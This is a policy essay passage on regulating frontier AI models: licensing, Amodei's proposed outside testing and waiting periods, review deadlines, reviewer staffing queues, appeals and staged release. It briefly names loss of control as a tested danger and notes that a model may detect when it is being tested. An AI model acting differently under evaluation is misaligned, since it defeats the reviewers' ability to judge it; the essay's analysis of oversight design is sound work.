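AEI also fears that licensing would protect incumbents from smaller firms, and it prefers standards that grow out of practice. Rogers's study of medical devices supports that fear. Brookings, another think tank, points out that licensing only the largest models would miss the many free ones that are good enough for most purposes. This gap matters less if the licence is meant to control only the most dangerous abilities, at least until free models acquire them.

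Under regulation by use, an agency that checks cars or medical devices would have no reason to test the general model's ability to find security flaws. Neither AI Now nor its opponents fully resolve this problem.

### Amodei's proposal

To address that gap, Dario Amodei suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) regulating the most capable models somewhat like aircraft. Outside testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds.

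In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still rejected a general pause. Lifland quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Under his proposal, Amodei would let the government also block training and internal use, through a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the rules.

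The wait applies to internal use, which a hold on release doesn't affect. Because it is a minimum wait rather than a reviewer's deadline, it doesn't depend on anyone accepting a file as complete. But an agency could lengthen it "substantially", and without a maximum it could become a hidden veto. It would also cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

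Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the effect is modest because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Their result is close to Lifland's, but they used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so it isn't independent support.

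Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. Over six more generations of Claude, the waits would total 84 days. Lifland also wants a longer wait than Amodei proposes, but sees some value in practising with a short one.

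Lifland doubts that any process can keep contested judgements out of decisions to block a model, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. He would still rather have the government make those decisions than leave them to the companies. Without an agreed test, a reviewer can more easily keep asking for more information, so the details of the procedure matter more.

### Questions and checklists

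When a reviewer asks a question, the clock should usually pause rather than reset, because a reset rewards reviewers for asking questions late. A reset is reasonable if the developer retrains its model during the review, since the earlier test results may no longer apply and the testers need a fresh period. The rules would have to state how large a change restarts the clock, or a reviewer could gain another month by asking for a trivial fix.

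A rule could also require reviewers to send all their questions in one request by a fixed day, somewhat as the FCC's antenna rules require of cities. But AI testers sometimes find a danger late, as happened with GPT-4. A sensible rule might set an early deadline for requesting missing documents but let reviewers raise new evidence of danger at any time.

Publishing what a complete file must contain would help both sides, and it needn't reveal the pass mark. Stern's study of medical devices suggests that publishing these requirements would also shorten reviews.

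The main objection to a fixed list of tests is that nobody yet knows which tests predict the worst harms, so the list could keep developers testing for outdated dangers. Reviewers could revise it every six months and judge each file by the version in force when the developer submitted it. That would spare developers the shifting demands that e-cigarette makers complained of. Reviewers would still need a way to add an urgent test.

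### Three models and one review team

Suppose three developers submit models on the same day to a team that can review one every 30 days. All three would pass. Each model loses half its value every six months, as in the earlier illustration. The table shows what happens to the last developer in the queue.

| Arrangement | Third model released | Review it receives | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default, one at a time | Day 90 | 30 days | 29% |
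| Approval by default on day 30, one at a time | Day 30 | None | 11% |
| Approval by default on day 30, time shared equally | Day 30 | 10 days | 11% |
| No default, three teams | Day 30 | 30 days | 11% |

With no default, the third developer waits 90 days for a 30-day review, and nobody learns anything about its model in the first 60. With approval by default, the second and third models go on sale before anyone has examined them. Sharing the time equally gives each model ten days, slightly less than Apollo had when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

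Approval by default would also give a developer with a doubtful model a reason to file in a busy month. Reviewers could respond by declaring the second and third files incomplete, which would leave those developers waiting with no decision date.

If three more models arrive every 30 days and there is no default, the last developer to file in the sixth round would wait 390 days. Its model could be obsolete by then, so staffing alone would act as a hidden veto.

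Under a milder default, the reviewer could extend the deadline once, for a fixed period and with published reasons, after which the developer could release the model to a limited group. The third developer would at least know when it could begin that limited release. Some customers might still get an untested model, so this default would suit moderate risks better than catastrophic ones.

More reviewers would shorten the queue without that compromise. At the recent rate of two models a month, two teams could keep up only if the models arrived evenly. A third team could handle the extra work in busy months, but it would sometimes be idle, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing.

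Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, so governments can staff oversight on a large scale when they want to. AI review would need far fewer people, but they would need skills that AI companies also want. Fees from developers could help pay these reviewers, at the risk of giving AI companies the kind of influence that drug companies have over the FDA's goals.

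### Reasons, records and staged release

If reviewers give their reasons in writing, the developer can respond to them. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes an FDA-style regulator for AI but suspects that the informal holds of June were worse, because a regime set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. But attackers could learn from detailed reasons what a model can do, so reviewers might give the developer the full version and publish a shorter one.

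An appeal would have to take days rather than months, so a standing panel of experts would probably have to hear it before any court did. Even a quick appeal would take reviewers away from other files, and developers with large legal teams would probably appeal most often.

The reviewing office should also report total time, since an agency can formally meet its deadlines while applicants wait much longer, as EPA's suspended chemical reviews show. The office could publish the number of days from first contact to final decision, separate the time it took from the time the developer took, and count withdrawals. With so few AI models under review, these figures might reveal which company had run into trouble. Having to publish the figures might also lead officials to rush the last few days of a review, as FDA's reviewers may have done.

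Staged release, in which a small group gets the model first, provides evidence from real use. This evidence is especially useful when a model can detect that it is being tested. But regulators may lose much of their influence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

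A developer would have more reason to finish such studies if the wider release depended on them. The rules would also need to set a date for deciding on that release, or a developer could be stuck with 20 approved customers indefinitely. Whoever picks the first customers can favour friends, so the selection criteria should be public. Even a small group of customers can leak access to an attacker, so a staged release is a poor substitute for testing when a single misuse could be catastrophic.
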